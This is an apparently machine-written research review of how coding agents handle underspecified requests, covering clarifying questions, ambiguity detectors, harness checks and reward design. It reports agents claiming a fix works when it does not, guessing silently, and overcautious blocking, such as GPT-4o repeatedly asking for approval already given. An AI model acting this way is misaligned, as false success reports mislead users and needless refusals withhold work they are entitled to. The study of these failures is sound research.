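Claude Code has a tool named AskUserQuestion, which pauses the work and shows the user a set of options. In one session in *SWE-chat*, the agent used it to confirm which workflow the user preferred. The product's entry in the AI Agent Index, a catalogue of deployed agents, is titled *Claude Code* and also lists a planning mode, permission prompts, and clarification "as needed". These features can make asking easier, but they are not evidence that Claude Code asks when it should.

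Permission prompts do little to help with underdetermined requests. Users decide whether the agent may run a command or edit a file, but a user who approves an edit to the export script may not have noticed that it sets the cut-off at 90 days.

Planning modes are more promising, since a plan can expose a wrong assumption before the agent writes any code. Liu and colleagues tested a simple version in which the agent wrote a plan and then carried it out.

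| Model | Tasks passed without a planning phase | Tasks passed with one |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 25.0% | 21.9% |
| Kimi-K3 | 21.9% | 17.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 3.1% | 3.1% |

The agents often stopped exploring too soon and then carried out a plan that covered only part of the task. The differences are small, at two or three tasks in 64. The experiment also did not test any company's planning mode, and it had no step in which a user corrected the plan, which is the main reason to show one. SWE-Interact does have the user review the plan, but it did not run the same tasks without that review. These results give reason to think that a planning phase alone does not close the gap, but they do not directly measure what a user's review adds.

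The HiL-Bench result is still the clearest evidence that the surrounding software matters. Codex did far better after Trinh and colleagues added instructions and a tool for asking questions.

### Asking or stating an assumption

None of these studies compares agents that ask with agents that state an assumption and wait for a correction on the same tasks. Their data still help in choosing between the two approaches, because the theoretical case for acting first depends on how soon the user looks at the result and how much work the agent has done by then.

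Half of Claude Code's turns last less than about 45 seconds. When the user will see the result within a minute, stating an assumption is nearly as good as asking a question. But about one turn in a thousand lasts more than 45 minutes, and by then the user may well have gone to do something else. It therefore makes sense to ask before starting a long stretch of work, while the user is still there.

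In SWE-Clar, two models went from passing almost none of the tasks to passing 39% and 49%, which supports asking early on large jobs. Clients can also supply much of the missing information early. In the Upwork conversations, an average of 69% of the requirements missing from a client's first request came up in the first quarter of the conversation. The rest came up later, when the freelancer may already have been at work. Asking at the start therefore reduces the number of assumptions but will not remove the need for them.

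Long conversations also take effort from users. With the demanding user in SWE-Interact, the agents went through about seven exchanges per task, and one run took 27 messages from the user and 332 commands to inspect the agent's work. A person would find that exhausting. An agent can save some of this effort by looking for answers before it asks, because about half of the later additions in SWE-chat were things the agent could have inferred. It can then put the remaining questions that affect the outcome into one message, with a proposed answer to each. If the user is absent, the agent can proceed on those answers where the work is easy to undo and list them at the top of its final message, but it should wait where the work is hard to undo.

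### Silent guesses in the logs

Records of real use show users' objections, which cover only the problems they notice. *SWE-chat* sorts these objections into corrections, rejections of the agent's work and reports that something still fails. In one example, the agent reported a successful fix and the user replied with a screenshot of the feature still broken. A user might not notice a wrong assumption about which accounts count as inactive, because it would not show up in a screenshot.

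Session logs can't show how often an agent guessed wrongly, because users don't catch every mistake. If an agent guesses wrongly in 20 sessions out of 100 and users catch eight of the mistakes, the logs contain eight corrections, the same number as for an agent that guessed wrongly eight times and was caught every time. A fall in corrections is also ambiguous, since the agent could be making fewer mistakes, or users may trust it more and check it less. Among Anthropic's staff, the average number of interventions per session dropped from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025. Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled over the same period, which suggests real improvement, but Claude also judged whether the tasks succeeded.

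The finding that 56% of SWE-chat sessions had an incomplete first message has the same limitation, because it reflects only requirements that somebody eventually raised. If neither the user nor the agent mentioned how to treat accounts under a legal hold, the annotators would have had no reason to mark the request as incomplete.

Measures of success can even count a silent guess in the agent's favour. Anthropic treats a session as a verified success if a model judges that the user got what they wanted and there is firm evidence, such as passing tests, a matching commit or the user's explicit approval. An agent that chose 90 days when the employee meant 180 could write tests that expect 90 days, pass them, commit the code and get the employee's approval. To find that mistake, someone would have to sample finished sessions at random, list the assumptions in the code and ask the people who made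 the requests whether each was right.

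## Detecting gaps without retraining the model

Most people who use a coding agent cannot retrain its model, but they can change its instructions, run it several times on the same request, add a second model to watch it, or set up the harness to block certain actions. Each method can expose a gap in the request that the agent would otherwise have filled by guessing without telling the user. The methods catch different gaps, and they interrupt people needlessly for different reasons.

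### Comparing programs written from the same request

If a request has several readings, a model that answers it repeatedly may write programs that behave differently. *ClarifyGPT* (Mu, Shi and colleagues, 2023) uses this to test whether a request is clear. A language model writes some inputs for the requested program, including awkward ones, and a simple routine creates more by making small changes, such as adding 1 to a number or repeating an item in a list. The model then writes several solutions, and the system runs them all on the same inputs. If the outputs are identical, the system treats the request as clear. If any differ, the model compares the conflicting programs, identifies the cause and asks the user about it. The system adds the answers to the request before the model writes the final code.

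In a trial with ten participants, this procedure raised GPT-4's pass rate on a set of short Python problems from 70.96% to 80.80%. The trial tested the whole procedure, so it doesn't show how accurate the check itself was, and GPT-4 is now a very old model. *A Survey of Vibe Coding with Large Language Models* (2025) nevertheless describes this kind of comparison as the most widely adopted way to detect ambiguous requirements.

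Suppose a model writes three versions of the accounts export. Version A removes customers who have not logged in for 90 days. Version B does the same after 180 days. Version C removes customers who have not bought anything for 90 days.

| Last login | Last purchase | Version A | Version B | Version C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 days ago | 5 days ago | Keep | Keep | Keep |
| 10 days ago | 200 days ago | Keep | Keep | Remove |
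| 120 days ago | 120 days ago | Remove | Keep | Remove |
| 300 days ago | 300 days ago | Remove | Remove | Remove |

The customer who logs in but doesn't buy shows that the kind of activity matters, and the one who left 120 days ago shows that the period matters. If the test data contained only the top and bottom rows, all three versions would produce the same file and the check would miss both gaps.

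It would also miss them if the model wrote version A every time. The outputs would then match on any data, and an employee who meant 180 days would get the wrong file without a warning. Matching programs show that the model interprets the request consistently, but that interpretation may have nothing to do with what the employee wants.

Writing more programs exposes more gaps but also causes more false alarms. If the model chooses 90 days nine times out of ten, five programs will all choose it 59% of the time (0.9⁵), and twenty programs 12% of the time. But programs also disagree because of bugs. If each has a 5% chance of a bug that shows up on the test data, a clear request will set off a false alarm 23% of the time with five programs and 64% with twenty.

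*Clarity Is Not Assumed* (2026) found that ambiguity increases disagreement between models and among one model's own answers, and suggests comparing several models. This would help when the models have different defaults. In the experiment by Gulati and colleagues, though, all three models defaulted to JSON when the user wanted a file for a spreadsheet.

### Testing a question before asking it

*CONTRA* works in the opposite direction, starting with possible questions. The model lists details that the request may leave open and writes two plausible answers for each. It drops questions that don't concern the program's behaviour. It also drops questions that the request already answers, but it must cite the text that answers them. For each remaining question, it writes three programs for each answer and runs all six on at least seven inputs. An output counts only if two of the three programs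 in a group agree on it, so a single buggy program cannot decide the result. *CONTRA* keeps the question if the two groups give different outputs on at least one input. After each reply from the user, the model reconsiders which of the remaining questions it still needs to ask.

For the export, the model might test 30 days against 180. This would expose the gap even if the model always chose 90 by default, because the method forces it to write programs for other readings. However, the model has to generate the question first. If it generates none about accounts under a legal hold, it will write no programs that treat them differently. The test also shows only that an answer would change the program, which is true of many recoverable gaps as well. In the main experiment, the model could consult only the text of the request, whereas a coding agent would also need to search the repository before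 asking a question.

With GPT-5-mini, running the programs improved precision less than the other two steps did. Leaving it out lowered precision from 36.2% to 28.0% but raised recall from 34.6% to 38.9%. Precision fell to 26.5% without the check for questions that the request already answers, and to 21.0% when the model did not reconsider its list after each reply. Someone who cannot run six programs per question could therefore get much of the benefit from these two steps, which take less computation.

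The researchers also built a Claude Code plugin that looks for unstated decisions after the agent has finished. In their demonstration, a user asks the agent to add support for Brotli, a compression format, to the Python library Requests. The agent reports success. The plugin then flags that Brotli needs version 1.25 of another library, while the project still accepts version 1.21.1, so some users would not get the feature.

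On 40 small tasks from six Python projects, only 2.9% of the decisions reported in the agent's final messages came with a full explanation: what the request had left open, what the agent chose and what it could have done instead. With the plugin, 46.3% did. Claude Opus 5 both reviewed the code and graded the messages, so human readers might have graded them lower. Even so, a full explanation lets the user correct an assumption that the agent would otherwise have left unstated.

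### A second model that watches for gaps

Edwards and Schuster (2026), in *Ask or Assume?*, divide the job between two agents. One explores the repository and edits the code. The other reads the record of that work and decides whether information is missing, so the coding agent doesn't have to judge whether it needs help. They tested this on shortened versions of the SWE-bench Verified issues. The figures below for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Kimi K2.6 come from *When Coding Agents Should Ask Instead of Guess* (2026), a blog article about the revised paper.

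| Setup | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Kimi K2.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Shortened issue, no questions allowed | 54.8% | Not given |
| Shortened issue, one agent that codes and asks | 61.2% | 61.6% |
| Shortened issue, separate detector | 69.4% | 69.4% |
| Full issue | 70.4% | 72.8% |

With the detector, Claude asked about 68.8% of the issues, averaging about three questions on each. It resolved 76.9% of the issues it did not ask about, and an agent that could not ask resolved 77.6% of the same issues. These figures imply that, on the issues Claude did ask about, the resolve rate rose from about 44% for the agent that could not ask to 66% with the detector. The detector was evidently good at finding the issues on which an answer would help. Claude could solve many of the other issues without the missing text. The blog article describes those other issues as already clear, which cannot be right, because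 the researchers had used an underspecified version of the whole set.

Edwards and Schuster call the system well calibrated because it asked less on simple tasks and more on complex ones, but an agent that asked whenever the work became difficult would show the same pattern. Their comparison includes no fully specified issues, so it can't measure false alarms. It also doesn't separate the benefit of dividing the roles from the benefit of having a model read the work a second time.

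With this design, the number of questions the user has to answer depends on the model. Kimi reached the same score as Claude but asked an average of 7.6 questions per issue across the whole set, against Claude's 2.1. The version with a detector also asked its questions earlier, with 85% in the early and middle stages of the work, whereas a single Claude agent asked 44% of its questions late.

*CONTRA* offers some evidence about unnecessary questions, because it tests all the methods described so far on the benchmark by Fang and colleagues, including its 80 complete problems. The results are averages over GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.5, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

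| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| An instruction to ask or write code | 41.6% | 19.3% | 25.3% |
| Separate detector (*Ask or Assume?*) | 33.0% | 23.6% | 27.3% |
| Comparing programs (*ClarifyGPT*) | 16.6% | 28.3% | 20.4% |
| Testing each question (*CONTRA*) | 45.4% | 38.0% | 41.2% |

Here the separate detector found only slightly more gaps than a plain instruction did, and a larger share of its questions were unnecessary. It may have had too little information, since these are short programming problems with no repository to explore. Comparing programs produced five unnecessary questions for every useful one, which would be expected if bugs often cause the programs to disagree. Even the best method missed more than 60% of the gaps.

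Precision doesn't show how many of the unnecessary questions concerned complete problems. The researchers give that figure only for a comparison of *CONTRA* with two coding harnesses, all running Qwen3.8-27B. *CONTRA* and Claude Code each questioned 5% of the complete problems, and OpenHands questioned 32.5%. Claude Code's rate was low partly because it asked very few questions, and it found only 6% of the gaps, compared with 21% for *CONTRA*.

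Better questions barely improved the finished code. GPT-5.5 uncovered more than twice as many gaps with *CONTRA* as with a plain instruction, but its pass rate on the incomplete problems rose only from 62.5% to 64.6%. It must have filled in many of the missing details correctly, or the tests did not depend on them.

### Separating doubt about the request from doubt about the next step

A single confidence score doesn't show whether an agent is unsure because the request is vague or because the best match is hard to identify. On a shopping site, the user may have written only "find me a shirt", or may have given a clear description that leaves the agent unsure which of twenty similar black shirts fits best. A question would help in the first case, but the second just needs a more careful search.

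Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, has the model give two scores at every step. The model first rates how much the request leaves open. A rating of 0 means there is exactly one correct interpretation, 0.5 means the user probably has a preference they didn't state, and 1 means critical details are missing. The model then chooses an action and rates its confidence that the action will help. If the rating for the request is 0.5 or higher, the model must ask the user for clarification. In the accounts export example, an agent could be 95% confident that its next edit will run and still rate the request at 0.5, because nobody has defined "inactive". Suri, Mathur and colleagues, in *Structured Uncertainty guided Clarification for LLM Agents*, draw a similar distinction for each input a tool requires.

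Matsnev tested the method in a simulated online shop and a simulated household, not on software. Each test had 100 tasks, half of which lacked something important, such as the colour of a product or the place to put a mug. The two simpler methods in the table use a single confidence score, and one of them also keeps past scores in the agent's record. The figures are F1 scores averaged over five models.

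| Method | Shop | Household |
|---|---|---|
| One score, discarded after each step | 0.18 | 0.39 |
| One score, kept in the record | 0.21 | 0.50 |
| Separate score for the request | 0.46 | 0.68 |

The separate score clearly did better than the alternatives, but F1 overstates how useful it was. When half the tasks are incomplete, an agent that asks about every task has perfect recall and 50% precision, which gives an F1 of 0.67. In the shop, only one of the five models beat that score, and average accuracy was 49%, about chance. In the household, accuracy averaged 68%, so the models could tell the two kinds of task apart to some extent.

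The scores also aren't comparable across models. When Matsnev raised the threshold for asking from 0.5 to 0.75 on household tasks, DeepSeek's F1 rose from 0.72 to 0.88, while GPT-5.1's fell from 0.64 to 0.07. Anyone using the method would have to set the threshold separately for each model, using tasks whose specifications are known to be complete or incomplete.

The extra ratings may distract the agent from its work. Average success over all the benchmarks fell from 28.6% with the simplest method to 27.0% with two scores. Matsnev also found failed runs in which the agent had debated the request at length and barely considered its next action. The 1.6-point drop is small given that each agent tried each task only once, but some individual results were much worse. DeepSeek completed 54% of the household tasks with a single discarded score and 23% with two scores, even though it caught nearly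 all the gaps.

### Checks outside the model

A harness can block an action even if the agent has detected no problem. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian's harness runs three checks before executing an agent's tool call. First, it confirms that every required field has a value. It then queries the system to verify any condition the action depends on, such as whether an earlier operation has finished, and retries up to five times. For actions that commit the user to something, a separate model checks the conversation for the user's approval of that particular action. If a check fails, the harness blocks the call, records the reason, and has the agent ask for the missing item, run one more limited check, or hand the decision to a person.

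The check for approval needs a model because people give permission in many ways. "Go ahead and delete the staging database as we discussed" is a clear instruction, but a filter that looks for "yes" or "confirm" would reject it. The model can still allow an unauthorised action or block an authorised one, and making it stricter will block more of both.

The test used 144 simulated scenarios about managing personnel records, servers and databases. In 120 of them, the agent should have held back because a required detail was missing, the action depended on something unverified, or the user had not authorised it. The other 24 supplied what was missing. Each cell below gives the share of hazardous actions the system blocked, then the share of authorised actions it completed.

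| Model | No policy | Instructions only | External checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53% / 79% | 83% / 4% | 90% / 92% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 68% / 71% | 78% / 79% | 90% / 83% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51% / 92% | 63% / 83% | 88% / 75% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69% / 25% | 76% / 4% | 91% / 75% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 62% / 29% | 76% / 8% | 90% / 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80% / 46% | 82% / 63% | 91% / 92% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 74% / 54% | 78% / 67% | 88% / 83% |

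With the external checks, every model blocked between 87.5% and 91% of the hazardous actions and completed between 75% and 92% of the authorised ones. In some of the remaining hazardous cases, the agent declined in its own words and never called the tool, which did not count as blocking the action. The figures for authorised actions are rough, since each scenario is worth four percentage points. More importantly, the researchers built the scenarios around the same three kinds of gap that the checks look for, so the results show only how well the checks work on anticipated problems.

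These checks can detect an empty field, but not whether a filled one matches what the employee meant. Suppose the company gives its agent a tool for removing inactive accounts, with a required field for the number of days. If the agent leaves the field blank, the harness will stop the call. If the agent enters 90, the call goes through, because the tool's schema (the list of its fields and the values they accept) requires only a whole number. The schema doesn't distinguish a number the employee chose from one the model made up. The harness could require a source for every value, but even a well-sourced 90 would leave it unclear whether to count from the last login or the last purchase.

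The problem is worse with coding agents because their tools are so general. An agent edits a file by supplying a file name and some text, and runs a command by supplying one line. Neither tool has a field for the meaning of "inactive", so the harness has no empty field to detect. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, study agents that overstep their instructions while working on live infrastructure, where a single command can do serious damage. In that setting the check for approval is more useful than the check for empty fields, because the harness can hold any command that deletes data until a person approves it.

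Somebody also has to write the rules, deciding for each tool which fields are required, which facts to verify and which actions need approval. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian think a small team could do this quickly for a limited set of tools, but that covering hundreds of different tools would take experts in each area and someone with the authority to set policy.

### When instructions are enough

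Instructions to be careful made GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro better at telling hazardous actions from authorised ones. If an agent blocked actions at random, the two percentages in the table above, hazardous actions blocked and authorised actions carried out, would add up to about 100. With the instructions, this total rose from 139 to 157 for GPT-5.4-mini and from 126 to 144 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. It fell from 132.5 to 87.5 for GPT-4o, which blocked many more hazardous actions but carried out only one of the 24 authorised ones, because it kept asking for confirmation that the user had already given.

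Coding experiments show the same split. In the test by Vijayvargiya and colleagues, strong encouragement to ask made Claude Sonnet 4 better at both questioning incomplete issues and leaving complete ones unquestioned, but Claude Sonnet 3.5 began to question complete issues. On FixedBench, permission to make no change helped agents leave working code alone but also made them more likely to leave broken code alone. In the *CONTRA* comparison, GPT-5.5 asked few questions when given a plain instruction; 59% of them were useful, but it found only 15% of the gaps.

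Adding an instruction takes almost no effort, so it makes sense to try one first and to retest it on both complete and incomplete requests whenever the model changes.

### Choosing a method

| Method | Extra cost | What it can catch | What it tends to miss | What may cause a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing programs | Several full solutions and a set of inputs | Readings that change the output | A default that every program shares | A bug in one program |
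| Testing each question | Up to six programs per question | Choices that the model thinks of | A question that nobody raises | A detail that the repository settles |
| Separate detector | Further model calls during the work | Gaps that appear before or during coding | A default that seems natural to both agents | A hard task with a complete request |
| Separate score for the request | A little more text at each step | Missing details that the model recognises | Gaps that the model rates too low | Details that the user doesn't care about |
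| External checks | Rules for every tool | Empty fields, unverified facts and missing approval | A plausible value with the wrong meaning | Approval that the guard model misreads |

Some entries in the last two columns are inferred from how the methods work, because no experiment has compared all five on the same software tasks.

Comparing programs takes the least compute when each one is a short function that runs in a fraction of a second. In a large repository, each extra program requires another complete attempt by the agent, and running it may require a database or a test server. *CONTRA* has a faster version that tests a question only when the model is about to ask it, which cut the number of tests by 66% to 96%. F1 barely changed for three of the four models, but Gemini 3.1 Pro's fell from 50.5% to 35.7%.

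Reviewing the code afterwards is cheaper still. In the Brotli demonstration, the agent took 40 seconds and $0.47 to write the code, and the plugin took another 105 seconds and $0.23 to report on it and test one of the agent's decisions. That is reasonable for an unmerged patch, but the review comes too late if the agent has already done something that cannot be undone.

Each method can catch some gaps that the others miss. On the accounts export, a detector could ask what "inactive" means before the agent edits anything, and comparing two short filters could give the employee a list of the customers affected by the answer. If the script also deletes the accounts, the harness could delay the deletion until the employee approves that list. These methods would protect an account under a legal hold only if a model asked about legal holds, someone had written a rule for them, or the employee noticed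 the account on the list.

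## Training agents to report missing information

Instructions, detectors and harness checks leave the model itself unchanged. Developers who can retrain a model may instead try to train it to report missing information without being instructed to or relying on a second model. Whether this works depends on what the training rewards, and the usual reward for coding agents encourages guessing.

### How training on test results teaches guessing

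In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, a program scores the attempt, and training makes the model slightly more likely to repeat what scored well. For coding agents, the score usually comes from running tests. Masud, Wasi and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 50 papers in *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* and recommended test results as the main reward for resolving issues whenever the repository has tests. Their summary table covers ten kinds of software task and includes no reward for asking a question or declining to act.

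Some systems avoid the overhead of running tests. SWE-RL, for example, rewards a patch for resembling a reference solution. For an underdetermined request, this could be even worse than using tests. Suppose a request doesn't define "inactive" accounts, and the reference solution sets the cut-off at 180 days. A patch that sets it at 90 days would earn almost full reward because only one number differs, while an agent that reported the missing definition would earn almost none.

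Most of the studies in this section use a method called GRPO. The model attempts the same task several times, and the method compares each attempt with the others:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation.

A positive advantage makes the model more likely to act that way again, and a negative one makes it less likely.

Suppose a model makes eight attempts at the accounts export. In six it guesses the wrong definition of "inactive", in one it guesses correctly, and in the other it changes nothing and reports that the request does not define the word. In the table, this last response is a flag.

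| Outcome | Attempts | Reward if only a pass counts | Difference from mean | Three-valued reward | Difference from mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lucky guess | 1 | 1 | +0.875 | +1 | +1.625 |
| Flag | 1 | 0 | −0.125 | 0 | +0.625 |
| Wrong guess | 6 | 0 | −0.125 | −1 | −0.375 |

If the reward counts only passes, flagging missing information scores the same as a wrong guess, and training discourages both. With the three-valued reward, the group's mean reward is −0.625, so flagging scores above average and training reinforces it, though it reinforces a lucky guess 2.6 times as strongly.

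The lucky guess does less harm than this suggests, because the six wrong guesses also affect training. The differences for all seven guesses add up to +0.125 if only a pass is rewarded, which makes guessing more common, and to −0.625 with the three-valued reward, which makes it less common. The model may still learn that "inactive" means 90 days, which could be wrong at another company.

Under the three-valued reward, a flag scores above the group mean whenever wrong guesses outnumber right ones. But training can reinforce flags only if the model produces them. Qwen 3 Coder never asked a question in Ambig-SWE when it had the choice, so it would have produced no flags to reinforce. Developers can avoid this problem by starting with supervised training, in which the model learns to imitate examples of the behaviour they want.

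### Rewarding abstention

In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared the three-valued reward with a two-valued reward on factual questions. The two-valued reward gave +1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else, including "I don't know". The figures below are averages over four question sets for Llama 3.1 8B, without access to search results.

| Training | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
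|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% |
| Two-valued reward | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0% |
| Three-valued reward | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% |

The two-valued reward eliminated abstention, as expected from the arithmetic. The three-valued reward lowered the share of wrong answers by 43 percentage points relative to the two-valued reward, and the share of correct answers by about six. Wei and colleagues overgeneralise when they say that abstention is penalised in any group that contains a correct answer. The group of eight above contains one and still favours the flag.

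In *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026) applied a related idea to code. They trained a small model, the solver, to answer a programming problem or abstain, and a second model, the auditor, to write a test that would expose a bug in the answer. During training, a controller switched between eight sets of rewards to find the best mix of outcomes. It scored a correct solution at 1, a mistake the auditor caught at 0.5, an abstention at 0.1 and an undetected mistake at −1.

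The solver submitted wrong code in 28.6% of attempts, down from 61.9%. A solver trained alone, with 1 point for passing and nothing for abstaining, ended at 62.2%. On a separate set of 400 contest problems, the new method produced wrong code 56.8% of the time, compared with 84.0% for a solver and auditor trained on fixed rewards of 0 and 1. The new method also solved fewer of those problems because it abstained more often. Agarwal and colleagues trained each version only once, so some of the difference may be due to chance.

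They also tried a simpler method, training the solver alone and giving it 0.1 points for abstaining. The solver abstained 97.5% of the time and solved 1.5% of the problems. It abstained on every contest problem.

This behavior did not maximize the expected reward. A correct solution earned 1 point, abstaining earned 0.1, and errors carried no penalty, so the solver should attempt any problem that it has more than a 10% chance of solving. A solver that passes 40% of problems would average 0.4 points by attempting them all and 0.1 by abstaining from them all. A likely cause is the division by the group's standard deviation. If seven attempts fail and one abstains, the abstention has an advantage of 2.65, the same as a single correct solution would have among seven failures. On hard problems, a small reward for abstaining therefore influences training as much as the reward for a correct solution.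 The paper does not test this explanation, but if it is right, developers can't make an abstention reward safe just by making it small.

### Doubt about success and gaps in the request

An agent may decline a task because it would probably get it wrong or because the request does not specify the correct behavior. In the first case the user might try a stronger model, but in the second the user has to decide what the behavior should be.

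The abstentions in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment were of the first kind. When they forced the trained solver to answer every problem, it failed 86% of those it would have declined, compared with 58% of all problems. On the contest problems, the figures were 99% and 85%. The solver had learned something about its own limits, but these were programming exercises with ordinary problem statements, and the training did not distinguish vague statements from difficult ones.

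Such a solver could easily get the accounts examples backwards. It might decline to speed up the export because the work is hard, yet confidently remove the inactive accounts because the code is easy to write. Rewards based on tests can't correct this, because a failed test looks the same whether the agent wrote bad code or wrote good code for the wrong interpretation of the task.

Wei and colleagues' method of labelling questions has the same limitation. For some of their comparisons, they sampled 256 answers to each question and treated the question as beyond the model's knowledge if every answer was wrong. An underdetermined request could easily fail to get that label. If each guess had a 1% chance of matching what the user wanted, at least one of 256 guesses would match 92% of the time.

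Teaching an agent to recognize gaps in requests requires training tasks with labels that describe the request. One option is to train on pairs like those in AgentAbstain, rewarding the agent for carrying out the complete version and for naming what is missing from the altered one. Because both versions require similar work, the agent could not do well just by estimating difficulty. Neither of these studies trained its models this way.

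### CLARITI's reward for good questions

Asking is often more useful than abstaining, so several groups have tried to reward good questions directly. Vijayvargiya and colleagues trained CLARITI, an 8-billion-parameter model that only writes questions. It reads the issue and asks all its questions at once, before a separate agent starts coding.

The researchers first estimated which information matters most. GPT-5 rewrote each issue in SWE-bench Verified three times, leaving out different combinations of their six categories of information. On 700 of these rewrites, a coding agent succeeded 23.7% of the time, compared with 43.8% when it had the full issues. The researchers then fitted statistical models that predicted success from the categories present, and used Shapley values to estimate how much each category contributed.

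An item's Shapley value is the average difference it makes across every order in which the items could be added. Suppose an agent succeeds 20% of the time with neither an error message nor a description of the expected behaviour, 40% with only the error message, 30% with only the expected behaviour and 44% with both. The error message adds 20 points if it comes first and 14 if it comes second, so its value is 17. The expected behaviour adds 10 points if it comes first and 4 if it comes second, so its value is 7. The two values add up to the full 24-point improvement.

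The researchers derived the reward weights from the average size of these values. The table gives the weights and the share of each model's questions in each category.

| Category | Weight | GPT-5's questions | CLARITI's questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error information | 0.340 | 10.2% | 26.4% |
| Implementation details | 0.184 | 16.4% | 12.3% |
| Version or environment | 0.163 | 19.5% | 16.1% |
| Reproduction steps | 0.143 | 30.2% | 19.6% |
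| Expected behaviour | 0.105 | 21.5% | 16.7% |
| External references | 0.065 | 2.2% | 5.5% |

The weights are uncertain. Their confidence intervals overlap, and Vijayvargiya and colleagues call their order only an indicative trend. They also report that the statistical models were right more than 80% of the time, against 52% for always predicting the more common outcome. But if only 23.7% of the runs succeeded, always predicting failure would be right 76.3% of the time, and the models would be only slightly better.

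The weights also measure how much a piece of information helps, but not whether only the user can provide it. A question about an error message, which the agent could often find for itself, carries three times the weight of a question about what the code should do. CLARITI can't make that distinction because it has no access to the repository.

Training had two parts. In the supervised part, CLARITI learned from 3,000 examples that another model had made by removing information from real issues and turning each omission into a question. After this it often asked about things the issue already stated, or fell back on generic questions. The researchers then used reinforcement learning on 1,000 more issues, with a reward in four stages:

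non-redundancy = 1 − (redundant questions / all questions)

diversity = 1 − (similar questions / all questions)

answerability = answerable questions / all questions

relevance = average weight of the categories asked about

The final reward is the average of the four stage scores. A judge model does the counting. If a set of questions scores below 0.5 on either of the first two stages, it gets zero for the later stages. The researchers did not use the coding agent's success as the reward because scoring each set of questions would have required a full coding run.

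Each stage prevents a different kind of bad question that the other stages would let through. Without the first, the model could read that a build fails with exit code 1, then get credit for an answerable question by asking for the exit code. Without the second, it could ask every user for their software version. Without the third, it could ask about internal details that no user can see, such as the order in which a program runs its middleware. The fourth discourages questions about information that rarely affects the result.

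However, no stage rewards the model for covering all the gaps, even when more than one is blocking. With the weights above, a single answerable question about an error would receive a reward of (1 + 1 + 1 + 0.34)/4 = 0.835. If the model also asked about the version and the expected behaviour, and the user could answer two of the three questions, the reward would fall to 0.717, even though the user had supplied more information. Even so, CLARITI's average rose from 1.5 questions after the supervised part of training to 3.0 at the end.

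### What CLARITI achieved

The main test used 250 shortened issues and a simulated user who answered from the full text. The table includes versions of CLARITI trained without some stages.

| Source of questions | Issues resolved | Answerable questions | Questions per issue |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.4% | – | 0 |
| CLARITI, supervised training only | 24.2% | 38.2% | 1.5 |
| CLARITI without the answerability stage | 24.4% | 34.1% | 2.5 |
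| GPT-5 nano | 29.6% | 33.9% | 5.2 |
| CLARITI without the relevance stage | 32.0% | 39.0% | 2.2 |
| GPT-5 | 35.6% | 36.9% | 5.1 |
| CLARITI, all four stages | 36.8% | 37.3% | 3.0 |
| Full issue, no questions needed | 41.6% | – | – |

CLARITI's lead over GPT-5 is only three issues out of 250, which could easily be chance. The clearer gain is in questions asked, with 3.0 per issue for CLARITI and 5.1 for GPT-5. The paper says that CLARITI reached 88% of the success rate with full issues, but an agent that asked nothing would already reach 54% of that rate. CLARITI closed 75% of the gap between asking nothing and having full issues, and GPT-5 closed 69%.

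The user still could not answer most of the questions. At these rates, the user could answer about 1.1 of CLARITI's questions per issue and 1.9 of GPT-5's. CLARITI therefore did as well with fewer answers, which is consistent with it asking for more useful information.

The stages clearly mattered, but not always for the reason the paper gives. Removing the answerability stage cut performance by 12.4 percentage points, which the researchers attribute to unanswerable questions cluttering the agent's instructions. Yet the share of answerable questions fell by only about three points, and GPT-5 nano did better with a slightly lower share. The version with only supervised training had a higher share than the final model but resolved far fewer issues. Its questions were about as answerable and relevant as GPT-5's, but it asked far fewer of them, so asking too few questions can evidently hurt as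 much as asking bad ones.

Every issue in the test was underspecified, so the researchers did not measure how often CLARITI would ask needless questions about a complete one. Its training also gave it no clear reason to ask nothing, because the first three formulas divide by the number of questions and are undefined when there are none. CLARITI still asked no questions about one Matplotlib issue on which GPT-5 asked only unanswerable ones. The researchers think this was probably a side effect of penalising bad questions rather than a learned decision to abstain. They also found that GPT-5 remained better at spotting gaps that take a deep understanding of the code to notice.

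### Rewarding questions during the work

CLARITI generates its questions before anyone looks at the code. Trinh and colleagues instead trained the coding agent itself to ask questions, using HiL-Bench tasks in which gaps in the specification emerge during the work. The agent, Qwen3 32B, received 0.3 points for each question about a planted gap and lost 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one. At the end, it received up to one more point, equal to the share of the task's gaps it had asked about, but nothing extra for passing the tests.

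If a question has a chance *x* of being relevant, its immediate reward averages

0.3*x* − 0.1(1 − *x*),

which is positive when *x* is above 25%. The final reward lowers this bar. On a task with four gaps, each new gap adds another 0.25 points, so a question is worth asking when its chance of being relevant is above about 15%. An agent that followed this rule could waste five questions for every useful one.

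The researchers say this reward preserves the aim of Ask-F1, but the two can rank agents differently. Suppose a task has four gaps. One agent asks two relevant questions and stops, and another finds all four gaps but also asks ten irrelevant questions.

| Agent | Training reward | Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Two relevant questions | 1.1 | 67% |
| Four relevant and ten irrelevant questions | 1.2 | 44% |

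The training reward favours the second agent, although most people would find that agent exhausting. This may be acceptable on HiL-Bench, where missing one gap ruins the result, but it doesn't reflect ordinary work well. The reward also gives no final points if the agent finds no gaps, a rule meant to stop the agent from avoiding questions. The rule has no effect, because the share of gaps found would be zero anyway.

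Trinh and colleagues trained one version of a model on 120 software tasks and another on 120 database tasks, then tested both on 30 held-out tasks of each kind. Precision, recall and the pass rate all rose when the training and test tasks were of the same kind. Each version also asked better questions on the other kind of task, though these gains were smaller. The paper shows the improvements in a graph but does not give the numbers.

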